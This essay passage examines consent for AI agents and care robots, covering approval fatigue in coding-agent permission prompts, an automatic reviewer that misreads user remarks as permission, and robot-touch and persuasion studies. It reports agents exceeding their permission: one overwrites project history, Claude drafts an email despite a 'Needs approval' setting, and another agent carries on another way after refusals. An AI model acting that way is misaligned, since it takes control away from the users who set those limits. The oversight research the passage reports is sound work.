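A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve requests unread. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful user would have approved those too. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they clearly read some of what it showed them.

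A test with a planted request is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and gave them coding work in a practice environment. Partway through, the software replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when it came early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. An automatic reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

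Anthropic was using these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Some of the decline over time may also have occurred because the hastiest testers were the ones who got through 50 requests. Even so, it is alarming that 86 per cent approved the command. In the earlier calculation about Ana's harder exercise, asking would be slightly worse than going ahead unasked if 86 per cent of unwilling people said yes.

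*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them, and 21 per cent said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

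These practitioners try to save their attention for the requests that matter:

- *Scope:* 81 per cent were more willing to grant access with clear limits, and 67 per cent were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task.
- *Risk:* 98 per cent were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, and 77 per cent took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.
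- *Reversibility:* 69 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23 per cent would never allow it. One interviewee kept backups and preferred to do any deleting personally.

This is a sensible way to divide one's attention, but it works only if people notice when a request is dangerous. Most of Anthropic's testers either didn't notice or didn't care. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports, and people probably remember reading more than they did. The survey also warns software designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since people may approve because they are tired or facing a deadline. A robot should be equally wary of concluding that it can stop asking Ana because she has said yes forty times.

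An automatic reviewer that replaces tired people still has to determine what they agreed to. In March, Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and the reviewer let 17 per cent through. In most of the failures Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls such remarks "approval-shaped evidence". A robot would make the same mistake if it treated Ana's agreement to walking practice as agreement to be tripped.

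Refusals can be just as ambiguous. After one practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way. It may have found a harmless alternative or done what the practitioner was trying to prevent. The researchers recommend letting people specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. If Ana refuses to let the robot hold her left arm, it needs to know whether she objects to being held by that arm or to being held at all.

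### Taking permission back

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their findings show that answering a permission request may give users little control, though they did not measure how anyone answered.

The commercial agents tended either to ask for permission very often, which risks tiring people, or to let an AI reviewer decide in ways users could not easily see or control. In one test, Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for an email tool, and it created a draft without asking. Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their request. That inference may have been correct, but the setting had led them to expect Claude to ask first.

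Withdrawing permission was sometimes harder than giving it. Once a user had given Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, access to a folder, Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke that access permanently within the app. Only six of the 21 proposed systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in May and June 2026, and such products change quickly, so particular faults may not last. But being unable to withdraw consent is a serious problem in any system, and it is far worse when a robot is holding someone.

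### Robots that touch people

An early experiment on physical contact seemed to show that people respond less favorably to a robot's touch when it warns them first. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), 56 students each lay in a hospital bed while a robot nurse reached out and wiped one forearm. The robot spoke before touching half of the students and after touching the rest. It told some that it was cleaning their arm and others that everything would be all right.

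Chen and colleagues expected the students to prefer a warning, but on 9 of the 11 measures students responded less favorably when they got one. Students who heard the robot speak first were more agitated, felt less positive and wished more strongly that it had not touched them. Only the difference in agitation was still significant after a strict correction for testing multiple measures. The robot's voice may have startled them, and the sight of its arm coming slowly towards them was already a warning.

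This is weak evidence against asking, because the robot announced what it would do without inviting an answer. Half of the "warnings" did not mention touching. The reassuring robot said only that the student was doing well and that the doctor would come soon. The students had agreed to take part in a study and knew that undesirable contact was possible, but they did not know that the robot would deliberately touch them. They learned this from the first wipe, and all 56 then let it touch them again.

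The robot's apparent purpose made a clearer difference. Although the movement was the same, ten students agreed that they would have preferred no contact when the robot seemed to be comforting them, and only one agreed when it seemed to be cleaning them.

Later robots have invited touch. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* (Howcroft, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 projects in which robots combined speech with touch, mostly in short laboratory studies. One of the robots, HuggieBot, says "Can I have a hug, please?" when someone comes near, and lets the person start the hug. The 48 participants in its studies liked quick responses and gentle squeezes, but the studies did not compare asking with hugging people unasked.

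An experiment with Pepper, a humanoid robot, came closer to testing the effect of words. With 25 students, Pepper only made gestures, such as holding out a hand. With another 25, it also spoke, for example saying "Shake my hand". Howcroft and colleagues report that speech greatly increased how often the students touched the robot but did not change how safe or likeable they found it. The students may have understood the gestures better. They may also have felt awkward about ignoring an instruction, in which case the extra touching does not show that they were more willing to touch the robot.

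*Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation much closer to Ana's practice. A robot guided 24 people aged 68 to 88 along a ten-metre path, and each person tried four arrangements: no contact, holding the robot's wrist, linking arms with it, and resting a forearm on its arm. In the three arrangements with contact, the robot offered its arm, asked the person to take it, and waited. Participants stayed closer to the robot and rated safety, trust and comfort higher when they held its wrist or rested a forearm on its arm. Their heart measurements showed slightly more stress with the robot than beforehand.

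The volunteers were healthy and fit, and an experimenter walked behind them and steered the robot. Leven and colleagues never had the robot take hold of anyone uninvited, so their results favour a steady arm over no arm but don't show whether asking helped. Their procedure is still a good one for a hospital to copy, because the robot doesn't touch a person who does nothing, though it would not work when Ana starts to fall.

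### Whether people can refuse a persuasive machine

Touch can also affect how people answer a question. In *The persuasive power of robot touch*, Laura Hoffmann and Nicole Krämer had a robot ask students whether they were interested in a course. It touched some of them on the hand as it asked, and those students showed more interest. PsyPost (2021) reports a sample of 48 students. Interest in a course is very different from consent to injury, but the result is a good reason for a robot not to hold a patient's hand while asking her to accept a danger.

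In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can give fully informed consent to social robots, which imitate human behaviour such as smiling or hesitating. Their paper is a legal and ethical argument, not an experiment. They think such robots inevitably mislead people about what they are, and that even people who know better respond to them socially. The robot may also seem to have the authority of a computer, which tempts people to let it decide.

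Their most striking evidence is an earlier experiment in which people did dull tasks for a robot. Whenever they tried to quit, the robot urged them to continue, and nearly half obeyed, even though the researchers had told them they could quit at any time. Some said they obeyed because they thought the robot could not respond to anything unexpected.

Berzuk and colleagues are right that information alone does not make consent free, but their doubts about social robots in general go too far. A patient can be charmed by a robot's painted smile and still understand that one session in a thousand ends in a fall. Deception matters most when it concerns what she is agreeing to, for instance if the robot seems to be watching her balance but is not. They similarly suggest that designers confine any false impression to matters with little bearing on the decision. Pressure is a more serious problem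 than deception. A robot that asks again after a refusal, or sounds hurt by one, will get agreement from people who are still unwilling, so it should accept the first no.

### Testing what a yes covers

The permission studies concern data, money and files, so it is hard to know how far they apply to bodily injury. Ana may listen more carefully when her own hip is at stake, or less carefully because she trusts the hospital, is in pain or wants to please the physiotherapist. The touch experiments involved gentle contact with volunteers. None of this research tested whether people who said yes thought they were consenting to a risk or to a harm.

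An invented experiment could test this without hurting anyone. Healthy adults put one arm in a robot's padded cuff, which stretches the wrist and might pinch the skin. The robot asks half of them a vague question:

> "You may feel a pinch. Shall I go on?"

It asks the other half a more precise one:

> "The cuff pinches people by accident in about one session in twenty, and I'll try to prevent that. I'd also like to pinch you once on purpose, to test your reflexes. You can say yes to one, both or neither."

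Before the cuff moves, a researcher interviews each participant in private, without knowing which question the participant heard. The researcher asks whether the participant has agreed to an accidental pinch, to a deliberate pinch, and to a pinch that the robot predicts but does nothing to prevent. Participants can also stop at this point for the same pay. The session ends after the interview, so nobody gets pinched.

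The private interview measures two failures. The first is getting a yes from an unwilling person, who agrees when the robot asks but tells the researcher they would rather stop. The second is a mistake about what the yes covers, as when a willing person thinks they agreed only to an accidental pinch but the robot has recorded permission for a deliberate one. Hardly anyone should say they agreed to a pinch the robot could have prevented. If many do, the question has led them to give up their claim to be treated with care, which nobody asked them to waive.

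The experiment could also test fatigue. The robot would first ask each participant either 2 or 50 routine questions, such as whether to raise the armrest, with the number assigned at random. With 300 participants, 150 would hear each version of the main question. If the precise wording cut misunderstandings from 40 to 25 per cent, a study of that size would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

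People may take a pinch less seriously than a fall, so the results would need checking with patients. A hospital could add the same private interview before real balance training, with a physiotherapist present to correct any misunderstanding before the robot moves.
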